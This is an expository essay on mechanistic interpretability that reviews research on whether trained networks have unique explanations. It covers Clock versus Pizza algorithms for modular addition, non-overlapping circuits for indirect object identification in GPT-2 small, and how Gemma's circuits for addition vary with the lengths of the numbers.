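Realists about algorithms think that a trained network implements one particular algorithm, and that interpretability should discover which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows that such an algorithm may exist, but argues that a realist needs evidence that singles it out. Pragmatists only ask that an explanation help someone predict or control the network, so they can accept several. They still need to check that an explanation does better than one fitted to a random network.

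The paper proposes stating in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. Which explanations are best is then a matter of fact, though there may be more than one. If so, researchers should report the whole set instead of just the one their method found. Restricting the forms an explanation may take helps when the evidence is too limited to distinguish between the explanations. If the network really contains several sufficient mechanisms, it helps more to ask further questions, usually by intervening on the network. Asking fewer questions never helps, because every explanation that answers the full list perfectly also answers the shorter one perfectly.

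How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on what the circuit is for. Either half of the hand-made network is enough for an engineer who wants a smaller network that computes XOR on single bits, but not for one who wants to know what happens if q fails or if the input is (0, 10). A company that gives a regulator one circuit as the reason for a model's decisions is claiming too much if another, equally faithful circuit would suggest a different reason. It could safely say that the circuit is sufficient on the inputs tested.

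For the hand-made network, the four formulas and the rule that combines them form one explanation that answers all of these questions. But that explanation is the network itself, so it is no simpler than the weights. Competing explanations appear when we leave something out, and people studying a network with billions of weights have to leave out almost everything.

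## Modular addition: whether trained networks use one algorithm or several

The XOR experiments found many explanations for a single network. Researchers have used modular addition to study whether different networks learn the same algorithm. The universality hypothesis says that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions, whatever their design or starting weights. If it is true, someone who understands one network already knows a lot about the others. In 2023 modular addition seemed to provide a counterexample, because networks that all answered perfectly appeared to use two different algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. Later measurements of the same networks found much less difference between them.

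### Numbers on circles

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 59, the sum 40 + 30 is 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. There are 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. The network scores each of the 59 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

Trained networks typically place the numbers on circles, as some large language models do. On a circle of frequency k, the number a has coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59. At frequency 1, the numbers go round in order, about 6.1° apart. At frequency 17, adding 1 moves a point 17/59 of the way round, and the neighbours of 11 on the circle are 4 and 18. Frequencies k and 59 − k give mirror images, so there are 29 different circles, and a network usually uses a handful of them.

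### Adding angles or adding vectors

Clock adds the two angles. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then scores each possible answer c by how close its point on the circle is to the result:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other number.

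Pizza averages the two points instead, which requires no multiplication of one input by the other. By a standard identity, the average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This vector points at half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. At frequency 1, the average for 40 + 30 points at 213.6° and the average for 5 + 6 points in the opposite direction, at 33.6°, although both sums are 11. The averages for any one answer therefore lie along a line through the centre, and the areas nearest to each line form a pair of opposite pizza slices.

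Doubling the angle turns both directions into 67.1°, which is where 11 lies on the circle. The network can do this roughly with the formula |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than about 0.17. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the length of the average remains in the result:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The table compares two sums that both give 11, using only frequency 1. The lead is the gap between the score of 11 and the scores of the closest other answers, 10 and 12.

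| Sum | Clock score for 11 | Clock lead | Pizza score for 11 | Pizza lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 30 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.862 | 0.0049 |
| 50 + 20 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.027 | 0.00015 |

Pizza almost fails on 50 + 20 because the two points are nearly opposite each other, so their average is close to the centre. At frequency 2 the same two points are next to each other, and the factor rises to 0.999. A network that adds up scores from several circles can therefore compensate for the pairs that each circle handles poorly.

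### The evidence for two algorithms

Neel Nanda and colleagues described the Clock algorithm in 2023, after reverse-engineering a small transformer that had learned modular addition. A transformer's attention layer moves information between input positions. The layer computes weights from the inputs and uses them to scale vectors that also come from the inputs, so it can multiply one input by another, as Clock requires.

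*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another in which all the attention weights had the same constant value. Both learned to represent the numbers as points on circles and answered perfectly, but they differed on two measurements.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. In Pizza the responses are the same, because only the sum of the vectors matters. In Clock they usually differ, because the effect of changing a depends on b. Zhong and colleagues measured a gradient symmetricity of 99.4 per cent with constant attention and 33.4 per cent with ordinary attention.

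Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on the difference, as in Pizza, and high if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other network.

The symmetry result is weaker evidence than it looks. With constant attention, the rest of the network receives little except the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients are almost bound to be symmetric. The dependence on distance is stronger evidence, and so is a further test in which Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

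Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention of intermediate strength, mixing constant and ordinary attention weights in varying proportions. Weak attention mostly gave networks that looked like Pizza and strong attention gave networks that looked like Clock, with a fairly sharp switch between them that they called an algorithmic phase transition. In wider networks the switch came at a higher attention strength, which they attributed to the growing power of the other layers. With a width of 1,024 they even found, after several tries, a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention.

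These comparisons cover only networks with clean circles, which were about a third of the one-layer transformers and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones. In other networks, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. Some of the loops may be several circles seen at once, since combining waves of different frequencies produces such curves.

### A Pizza network with Clock's scores

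The scores turned out to be a poor guide to the algorithm. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer with constant attention, which should have been a clear case of Pizza. But its scores fitted the Clock formula better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86 for Pizza.

They traced this to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, twice as high as the main one. It adds a term proportional to

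−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 50 + 20 at frequency 1, the Pizza factor is only 0.027, but −cos(w(a − b)) is 0.999. The extra term is strongest where the Pizza factor is weakest, so the total depends less on a − b. The network still averages vectors, but its scores look more like those of a network that adds angles.

Yip and colleagues also explained how the neurons double the angle so accurately. Each one responds most strongly to a particular direction φ, and its effect on the scores is set to the direction 2φ. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

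∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc)

The integral runs over a full circle, and s is half the summed angle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates the integral. For the network's four main frequencies, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent on average.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, warn more generally about comparing formulas by fit. They generated artificial scores from each formula and found that the Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in pure Pizza scores, and vice versa, so a good fit to one formula is not evidence against the other.

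### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that all these networks follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

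This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and cannot be split into smaller factors. But a circle can still narrow down the answer to a group of neighbours, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Suppose the answer is 11 and we keep two neighbours on each side:

- the circle of frequency 1 gives 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13
- the circle of frequency 17 gives 56, 4, 11, 18 and 25

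Only 11 is in both groups. The scores show the same effect. With frequency 1 alone, 11 has the highest Clock score by only 0.0057. Adding the score from frequency 17 increases that margin to 0.27, and 4 and 18 have the next-highest scores.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score clearly above the others grows only logarithmically with n. For n = 59, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores more than 0.4 above every other answer, where the maximum score is 4. Nanda's team had found between three and eight frequencies. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks for many different values of n, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. For n = 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

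The template covers both Clock and Pizza. Both scores contain cos(w(a + b − c)), which is higher for numbers nearer the answer on each circle. McCracken and colleagues describe Clock and Pizza as possible ways to implement the same abstract algorithm. Finding the template in every network therefore doesn't show whether the networks calculate in the same way.

Their findings about individual neurons are more specific. In the first hidden layer after any attention, nearly every neuron computes approximately

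cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

before its ReLU, where φ and ψ are constants called phase shifts. This holds in networks with ordinary attention too. It is a wave in a plus a wave in b, not the product that Clock was supposed to have computed by then.

### The same disc in both kinds of network

In December 2025 Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), worked out what such neurons represent as a group. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, each neuron's value is

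(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

All the neurons of one frequency then depend on two numbers, the coordinates of Pizza's vector sum. The points with these coordinates, plotted for all pairs of inputs, fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons preserve all four coordinates of the two original points, and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the circle that Clock would produce at this stage.

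To check this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one network labelled Pizza and one labelled Clock from Zhong and colleagues' published collection. In both, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in a frequency's neurons. The plots showed filled discs; the percentage alone could not have ruled out a circle, which is also two-dimensional. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a was close to b, a pattern that had been considered typical of Pizza.

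A simpler network that receives the sum of the two vectors and has no attention also formed a disc. A network that receives the two vectors concatenated formed a torus, with four components that each explained about 25 per cent of the variance. Across 703 trained networks, the phase shifts in the two kinds of transformer had very similar distributions, though the difference was statistically significant. A method that counts holes in a shape gave the same results for networks with one, two and three layers.

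### Which claims survive

These results contradict the claim that transformers with ordinary attention add the angles before their first hidden layer. They also undermine the sharp division into two algorithms, because the networks thought to use the Clock algorithm begin with the same vector sum as the Pizza algorithm.

The networks do still differ on the 2023 measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both measures on every combination of inputs and outputs, and neither always distinguished the two kinds of transformer, though gradient symmetricity came closer. They concluded that both measures reflect how far φ and ψ differ, which is a matter of degree. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons also contain a term that depends directly on a + b, so attention does some multiplying, but too little to account for the calculation. The phase transition may therefore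 be a real change in how the scores behave, but not a switch from one algorithm to another.

The broader claim that a network's design affects its solution also holds. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that networks with concatenated inputs behaved radically differently, and the torus explains why. Getting from the torus to the right answer requires exactly the angle-addition formulas that define Clock, so the networks that most resemble Clock have no attention. Sager and colleagues also used concatenated inputs, and every network they checked had a distance irrelevance above 0.97 and no trace of the Pizza formula.

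Whether all this amounts to one algorithm depends on how closely one looks:

| What one compares | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| General method | narrow down the answer on several circles | same | same |
| First hidden layer, per frequency | disc | disc, plus a few product terms | torus |
| Effect of a − b on the right answer's score | strong | varies between networks | slight |

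Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as versions of one solution, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. This is a looser standard than the change of basis that mathematicians allow for matrix schemes, because a change of basis can be reversed and flattening loses information. The torus separates 40 + 30 from 30 + 40, but the disc merges them. The disc also squeezes pairs of nearly opposite points, such as 50 and 20, towards the centre, while the torus keeps them fully distinguishable. If any flattened version counts as the same solution, universality becomes easier to confirm, but finding it reveals less about an individual network. Removing a counterexample also doesn't prove the universality hypothesis, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say only that it may be true after all. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 paper on modular multiplication,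 still cites Clock and Pizza as a demonstration that one task can have several algorithmic solutions.

Networks that share an algorithm can still use different frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) lists the frequencies from four training runs on addition modulo 113. One run used 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. These two sets differ by more than a renaming of the numbers. Multiplying every number by the same constant preserves modular addition and changes all the frequencies together, but no constant turns the first set into the second.

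The number of neurons can vary too. Sager and colleagues trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Standard training concentrated the calculation in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the calculation spread over about 254. They regard the algorithm as the same in both cases, although the shared formula explained only 57 and 42 per cent of the variation in the scores, respectively. The formula alone was enough to answer every test question correctly, and much of the remaining variation seemed to differ between training runs. The spread-out networks performed better when neurons were removed, and the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

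### A parallel dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that combine permutations, or reorderings. Five objects have 120 permutations, and the network is given two of them and has to name the one that has the same effect as applying both in succession. Chughtai and colleagues argued that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. This generalises Clock, since a rotation can also be written as a matrix. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded that its neurons rely on cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the second object to fourth place.

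Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were true of the same neurons but incomplete. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, in one case five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each neuron tracks how particular vectors move. This also explained why networks learn one type of matrix more often than another of the same size. The more common type needs only five vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

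Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a proof that a network is accurate. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee correct answers without trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. Of the 100 networks they trained, proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time that trying every pair took. These proofs gave no guarantee for about half the networks, many of which did not have the structure the explanation describes. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically.

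Interventions gave less decisive evidence. Stander and colleagues had used them to support their coset explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation cannot be right, the results still supported it. An explanation can therefore pass these tests and be false, though failing them can still refute it.

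## Indirect objects in GPT-2: network circuits that barely overlap

The networks that learned modular addition were small and did nothing else. Language models learn many tasks at once from ordinary text, so explaining how a model does one task requires first finding the parts that matter for it. One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification, usually in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. A team described a network circuit for this task in 2022. Researchers searching the same model have since found many more, including pairs with few connections in common.

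### Two names and 32,500 connections

A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The next word should be "Anna", the name of the person who receives the ball. Choosing the name that occurs only once gives the right answer. That name comes first in half of the prompts and second in the other half ("When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to"), so always choosing the first name would be right half of the time. Researchers often count an answer as correct if the model gives "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom", so guessing scores 50 per cent.

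GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and one MLP block, an ordinary network of neurons that works on one word at a time. Every head and block adds its result to a running total, so the input to each later part is a sum with one term for the text itself and one for each earlier part. Each term counts as a connection, or edge, because a researcher can remove it and leave the rest. A head has three separate inputs, two that determine which words it copies from and one that determines what it copies. Counting the edges into each input separately gives about 32,500 in total. A network circuit is a subset of these edges.

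Removing an edge means replacing the value it carries. Zero ablation replaces the value with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resampling, often called patching, with its value on another prompt, such as one with different names.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used interventions of this kind to trace a network circuit by hand. In their account, some heads detect the name that occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. When they disabled the name movers, backup heads that normally did little took over. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in another model in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

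Programs now do most of the searching for circuits. ACDC, from 2023, works backwards from the output, tries removing each edge, and leaves it out if the model's predictions barely change. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, which is faster but less exact. DiscoGP gives each edge an adjustable score and uses gradient descent to decide which edges to keep. It looks for a small set of edges that gives the right answers on its own and whose removal leaves the model doing no better than guessing.

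### Ninety-six shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, added a penalty to DiscoGP's objective for choosing edges that an earlier search had chosen. Two searches of GPT-2 small then found subsets A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each subset produces the correct answer to every test prompt when all other edges carry zeros. They share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them.

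Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random subsets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and A and B share roughly twice that, which is still very few. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starts overlapped by 18.5 per cent. The penalty also worked on other tasks, such as choosing between "herself" and "himself" or naming a variable in a comment on Python code, with overlaps of 5 to 11 per cent.

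The two subsets overlap more in their components than in their edges. A contains 68 per cent of the model's components and B contains 73 per cent, and 64 per cent of the components in either subset are in both. Much of the difference is therefore in how information travels between shared components.

Chen and colleagues argue that such subsets are alternative mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the subsets exist. Even if a subset can do the task when everything else is set to zero, the full model may not rely on it.

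Another measurement makes it less likely that A and B are independent mechanisms. Removing A from the full model lowers accuracy to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though the remaining edges include 1,193 of B's 1,289 and B solves the task alone. In the hand-made XOR network, removing one half left the other working. Here, either some of the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or edges outside B interfere with it once A is gone. Running only B's 1,193 unshared edges would help to settle which.

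### Twenty searches and three edges

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times, with and without the penalty. They did the same for Pythia-160M, a model of similar size.

| Model and search | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges found every time | Edges found at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random starts only | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| GPT-2 small, with penalty | 929 | 99.6% | 11 | 7,382 |
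| Pythia-160M, random starts only | 2,303 | 80.1% | 50 | 11,112 |
| Pythia-160M, with penalty | 2,215 | 79.6% | 39 | 11,470 |

The searches all found the same 11 edges out of 7,382. This overlap is small, but 20 random subsets the size of these circuits would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The 11 edges alone also reach over 90 per cent accuracy.

Among the 11, Chen and colleagues found three edges that reach 86.7 per cent by themselves. They form a single path from the text through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. Wang's team had already found that this head lowers the probability of names it attends to, which may explain how three edges could be enough. Without the edges that direct its attention, the head should attend equally to all earlier words. It would then suppress the name that occurs twice about twice as strongly as the other name,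 so the circuit would predict the other name. If this is right, the three edges solve the task by a crude form of counting. The full model does direct the head's attention, so it may work differently.

The three edges also look hard to replace. Removing them from the network circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and searches that could not use them never found a network circuit with accuracy above 80 per cent. In the full model, removing any one of the three lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent.

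Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no component is indispensable, because they could avoid all three edges by searching separately for each order of the names. But separating the orders changes the task. If the right name always comes first, a network circuit can succeed by choosing the first name without detecting which name is repeated. The result for single edges is sound, but in their searches on the mixed task they found no good substitute for the three edges together.

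Other search programs also give unstable results. ACDC chooses different edges if it goes through the heads of a layer in a different order, though the order should not matter. Edge attribution patching chooses different edges if only the names in the prompts change. Edge Pruning's results depended heavily on what the network circuit had to reproduce. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4 per cent when they only had to make the right name more likely than the wrong one, and 34 per cent when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce only a small part of the model's output.

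### A counting argument for low overlap

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many network circuits. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, whichever other edges are present. The effect of a subset is then the sum of its edges' contributions. Divide the range of possible sums into small boxes. If there are more subsets than boxes, at least two subsets must fall into the same box, so their effects are nearly equal. For subsets of s edges out of E, this must happen when

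(number of ways to choose s edges from E) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where D is the number of output scores measured across all prompts, B is the largest contribution an edge can make to any score, δ is the width of a box, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If a box contains enough subsets, some pair in it must also have low overlap. Finally, if the model always prefers its answer by a clear margin, small differences in the scores don't change the answer.

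The assumption that each edge contributes a fixed amount is doubtful. In the three-edge path, the first two edges contribute nothing if the third is missing. The proof also leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the running total in a real transformer. Finally, two subsets in the same box resemble each other but could both differ from the full model, so the proof needs a separate assumption that they resemble it.

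The number of boxes also at least doubles with each measured score. The proof simplifies GPT-2 small to 156 removable edges, which gives fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ subsets of any one size, so the inequality cannot hold with 156 scores or more. The theorem shows how circuits could have little overlap, but the evidence that they do in GPT-2 comes from the searches.

### Seventy-five network circuits for copying

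*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, draws a very different conclusion from similar findings, although one researcher, Jingcheng Niu, worked on both papers. Its main task is copying. The model reads a series of unrelated words that ends by repeating five words from the beginning, and it must produce the word that followed them the first time. The researchers kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, took three samples of prompts for each, and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 network circuits.

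Network circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 37 per cent on average. At first, these results seem to show that the models have special mechanisms for rare words.

To test this, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges helped 81 to 97 per cent as much on the other conditions as on the one they came from, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly on their own condition. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

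This shared core includes edges found in most of the five conditions. The edges found in all five recovered 71 per cent of accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Taking the intersection of many searches, as Chen and colleagues did, can therefore make a shared mechanism look smaller than it is. If a model has several interchangeable connections for one step, each search may keep a different one, and the step is then missing from the intersection.

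The researchers also ran interchange interventions on the full models, copying the internal state at the last word between runs with words from different frequency bands. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both runs used the same band. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that edges from one band helped on the others, but the network circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

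### Two mechanisms or two samples of one

The two papers agree that a search can return many different faithful subsets, but they disagree about what those subsets are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three possible reasons for this variety: an unstable search, several equally good ways to isolate one mechanism, and several independent routes in the model. Its evidence supports the first two. To establish the third, researchers would have to remove several network circuits in a targeted way and test what the model can still do.

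To check that their method would find two mechanisms if two existed, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known routes. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, disabling the attention heads in layers after the first damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. The network circuits that ACDC found for the same route overlapped by 79 per cent on average, compared with 21 per cent for different routes. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are this separate.

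In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used failed transfer as evidence of different mechanisms within one task. They varied the indirect object task by adding a third person, rephrasing the sentences or replacing names with letters, then tested whether the network circuit for each variant worked on another. Across three models, they compared 21 pairs of variants. Both circuits transferred in three pairs, only one did in 14, and neither did in four. Those last four pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other.

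The opposite mistake, treating two mechanisms as one, is also possible. Rai and colleagues mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box and ran one search on the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting network circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means matching the full model. Network circuits found on one task alone scored at most 0.12 on the other. The mixed circuit's faithfulness scores therefore did not reveal that the search had combined two mechanisms.

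Circuits A and B in GPT-2 already succeed on the same prompts, so testing transfer between frequency bands or sentence types cannot show whether they use the same mechanism. A better test would use inputs on which they might fail differently, such as sentences with three names. If they made the same unusual mistakes, that would suggest one mechanism. Swapping internal values between them would be a stricter test. If a value that means "Tom occurs twice" in A had the same effect when copied into B, the two circuits would share at least that step, even if they passed the value along different edges.

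### How the test affects the answer

The choice of replacement values can decide whether a part seems important. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most for each question. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 values with those from a different question also had almost no effect, because these neurons have nearly the same values for every question. The model's preference depends on these neurons being on, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular city.

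In the copying study, when the researchers used resampling, edges from one frequency band helped 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on their own band than on others. With zero or mean ablation, they found no significant advantage. This is consistent with the advantage coming from the test, but zero ablation also reduced the three largest models' accuracy to almost zero, which left little to compare.

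Whether a network circuit is evaluated by component or by edge matters even more. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For the edges found in all five conditions, the looser method raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. An incomplete network circuit can therefore look nearly perfect. The looser method also makes it harder to see that two network circuits differ. A and B, for example, overlap by 64 per cent in components but only 4 per cent in edges.

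### Components that serve every task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, proposed that a network circuit should also be consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter from one prompt to the next, and specific if removing it hurts its own task more than others. They tested six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and science questions, on five models with two to four billion parameters.

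Network circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent across a task's prompts but not specific to that task. With the main scoring method, a task's common components made up a median of 89 per cent of the network circuit for a single prompt. But removing another task's network circuit harmed performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

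Individual MLP neurons showed the reverse pattern. The median share of common neurons was only 4 per cent, but removing them lowered accuracy on the task by 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. The exception was the indirect-object task, where removing its neurons left accuracy unchanged. This may be because attention heads perform much of the computation, as they did in the 2022 network circuit for GPT-2.

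Li and Subramani also compared two methods of scoring components. For the same task, the two methods produced network circuits that overlapped by 23 per cent. One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, produced network circuits that overlapped by 56 per cent on average. Changing the method can therefore alter a network circuit more than changing the task does, so neither high nor low overlap reliably shows whether two mechanisms are the same.

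### Every subset of twelve neurons

The essay *Neural networks are already clean* reports that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In a second experiment, Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires. Each question had two steps. For example, to answer who killed the father of the film's main character, the model must first find Simba and then Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the values of the neurons in each subset with their values from a run on the first step alone.

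Across three models with one to two billion parameters, copying all 12 values made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never did this. The smallest subset that was enough had one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These pairs are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they seem, because a group of neurons that can change an answer could not necessarily have produced it. Most neurons had small effects that simply added together, so many small groups can change the model's answer when it only slightly prefers "Scar". Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's preference was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, and the experiment was small, so the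 exact figures may not hold up.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

If overlap is a poor measure of sameness, one alternative is to compare what the parts represent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, treats an interpretation as the algorithm that explains a model's behaviour on a task. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if and only if all their possible implementations are equivalent. This definition allows many network circuits to share one algorithm, because it compares the whole range of implementations instead of one subset with another.

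Nobody can check every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They perturb each model in suitable ways and compare the resulting internal representations. If two models share an algorithm, some suitable perturbation of one should make its representations resemble the other's. If no reliable difference remains across the perturbations, they treat the models as equivalent.

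On a toy task, the method separated hand-designed algorithms that were known to differ. On the indirect object task, it grouped GPT-2 models of different sizes together and did the same for Pythia models, in line with earlier work on their network circuits. This suggests that an explanation of a small model could also apply to a larger one from the same family. The result depends on which perturbations are suitable and how one measures similarity.

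These experiments compared whole models, but the same method could compare A and B as if they were separate networks, because each can run alone with all the other edges set to zero.

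## Addition in language models as the numbers get longer

Reading a program that generates adder circuits usually shows whether it uses one design at every length or switches designs at some point, such as 17 columns. A language model has no such program to read. It learns addition from text and uses the same weights for 3 + 5 and 48,213 + 90,577. Its training doesn't require it to use the same method for both, so only experiments can show whether it has one method for all lengths or several.

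### Sixty-four kinds of sum

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looked for an answer in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion weights. Sun sorted addition problems by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight, which gives 64 subtasks. For each subtask, every one of the model's roughly 79,000 edges received an importance score:

importance of edge e = average over problems of (score without e − score of the full model)

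The score measures how well the model predicts the next piece of the answer. Sun removed edges by resampling, which replaces their values with values from other problems in the same subtask.

Sun kept all the edges instead of selecting a circuit, and compared their rankings between subtasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Circuit stability is the average of this correlation over pairs of subtasks.

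If a correlation of 0.6 counts as equivalent, the subtasks form roughly five clusters:

- the two numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is clearly longer
- the second number is clearly longer
- one of the numbers has a single digit.

At a threshold of 0.4 there is only one cluster, which Sun takes as a sign that some parts of the model matter for all addition. This may well be right, but a single cluster is weak evidence. A cluster includes all subtasks connected by a chain of similar pairs, so subtasks at opposite ends of a chain can have very different rankings. Similarly, small changes in stack size led from insertion sort to mergesort.

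Sun also measured accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask. The order of two numbers makes no difference to their sum, but it often made a difference to Gemma:

| Digits in the two numbers | Accuracy, longer number first | Accuracy, shorter number first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 79% | 58% |
| 6 and 2 | 70% | 47% |
| 6 and 3 | 63% | 41% |
| 7 and 6 | 28% | 22% |
| 8 and 1 | 69% | 71% |

Only the swaps in the first three rows changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but putting the longer number first raised accuracy for 23 of the 28 possible pairs of lengths.

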